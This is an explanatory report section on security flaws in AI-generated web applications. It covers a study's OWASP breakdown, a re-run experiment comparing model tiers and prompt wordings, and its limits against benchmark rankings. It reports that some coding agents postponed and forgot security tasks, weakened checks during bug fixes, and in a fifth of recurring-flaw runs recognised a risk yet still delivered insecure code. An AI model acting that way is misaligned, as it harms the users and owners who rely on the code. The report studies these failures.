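The flaws in vibe-coded applications look quite different from those in a typical benchmark. Deng and colleagues sorted the flaws in their study by the categories of OWASP, a foundation that publishes a list of the ten main risks to web applications. The table leaves out the two smallest categories.

| Category | Share of the 1,186 flaws | Applications affected |
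| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken access control | 28.6% | 64.0% |
| Injection | 16.8% | 54.0% |
| Authentication failures | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Cryptographic failures | 9.4% | 36.5% |
| Security misconfiguration | 9.1% | 36.5% |
| Supply chain failures | 6.2% | 28.0% |
| Security logging failures | 5.4% | 28.5% |
| Insecure design | 5.2% | 25.0% |

Access control, misconfiguration, the supply chain (which includes outdated dependencies) and design together account for 49% of the flaws. Tests of single functions rarely cover these flaws, because the right answer depends on information outside the function. Injection, cryptography and logging, the three categories that contain Veracode's four weaknesses, account for only 32%, and they include many other weaknesses.

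Some flaws appear only as a program changes. In one application, an agent added a check for a valid key to its new routes but left 11 older ones open. In another, the login code had a note to add password checking later, but nobody did, so the site let people in without it. About 22% of the flaws came from protections that didn't reach all the code, tasks that the agent postponed and forgot, or bug fixes that weakened a security check. These mistakes have little chance to occur in a benchmark that scores one answer to one request.

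Other flaws depend on what the user does. One application exported database backups that its owner was supposed to keep out of the project's public files. The owner published them, exposing email addresses and scrambled passwords.

Deng and colleagues had no human-written applications for comparison, so their study doesn't show that AI made these flaws more common. Web applications that beginners write by hand may be just as flawed. The 91% also depends on how thoroughly the auditors searched. An earlier study, which Santos de Moura and colleagues cite, found exploitable flaws in at least 11% of 2,500 PHP websites written by GPT-4.

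### Do field results match benchmark rankings?

Deng and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to a benchmark. They took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the mistake, and asked an agent for the same feature again. Each set-up had three attempts per flaw:

| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw came back |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (weakest model) | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (middle model) | 25.7% |
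| GPT-5.6 Sol (strongest model) | 26.2% |
| Terra, asked for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Terra, with added security guidance | 11.9% |
| Terra, with detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

The weakest model did worst, which fits the finding on CWEval that compact models usually write less secure code than flagships. But the strongest model did no better than the middle one, and the wording of the request mattered more than the choice of model. Deng and colleagues think the detailed instructions led the agent to follow the specification too literally. In a fifth of the runs where the flaw came back, the agent had identified the risk and still delivered insecure code.

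The field results and Veracode's benchmark rank Python and JavaScript differently. Schreiber and Tippe found weaknesses in 16% to 19% of Python files and about 9% of JavaScript files, but models do slightly better in Python than in JavaScript on Veracode's tasks. The field results don't show that Veracode's order is wrong, because the files came from much older models and CodeQL has different checks for the two languages.

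Veracode's table and the Vibe Security Radar also seem to rank tools differently. In October, *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Claude and GPT-6 lead Veracode's table. Yet Claude Code accounts for eight of the ten most recent entries on the Vibe Security Radar page from March. That count is very little evidence about its security, because Claude Code writes a great deal of code and signs much of it, while Codex leaves almost no trace in commits.

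None of these studies links a model's benchmark score to the vulnerabilities that people later find in its code. That would require knowing which model wrote each change, how much code it wrote in total, and how long that code had been in use. Commit signatures are not enough to identify the model, since a line such as "Co-authored-by: Claude" identifies the tool but not the model version.
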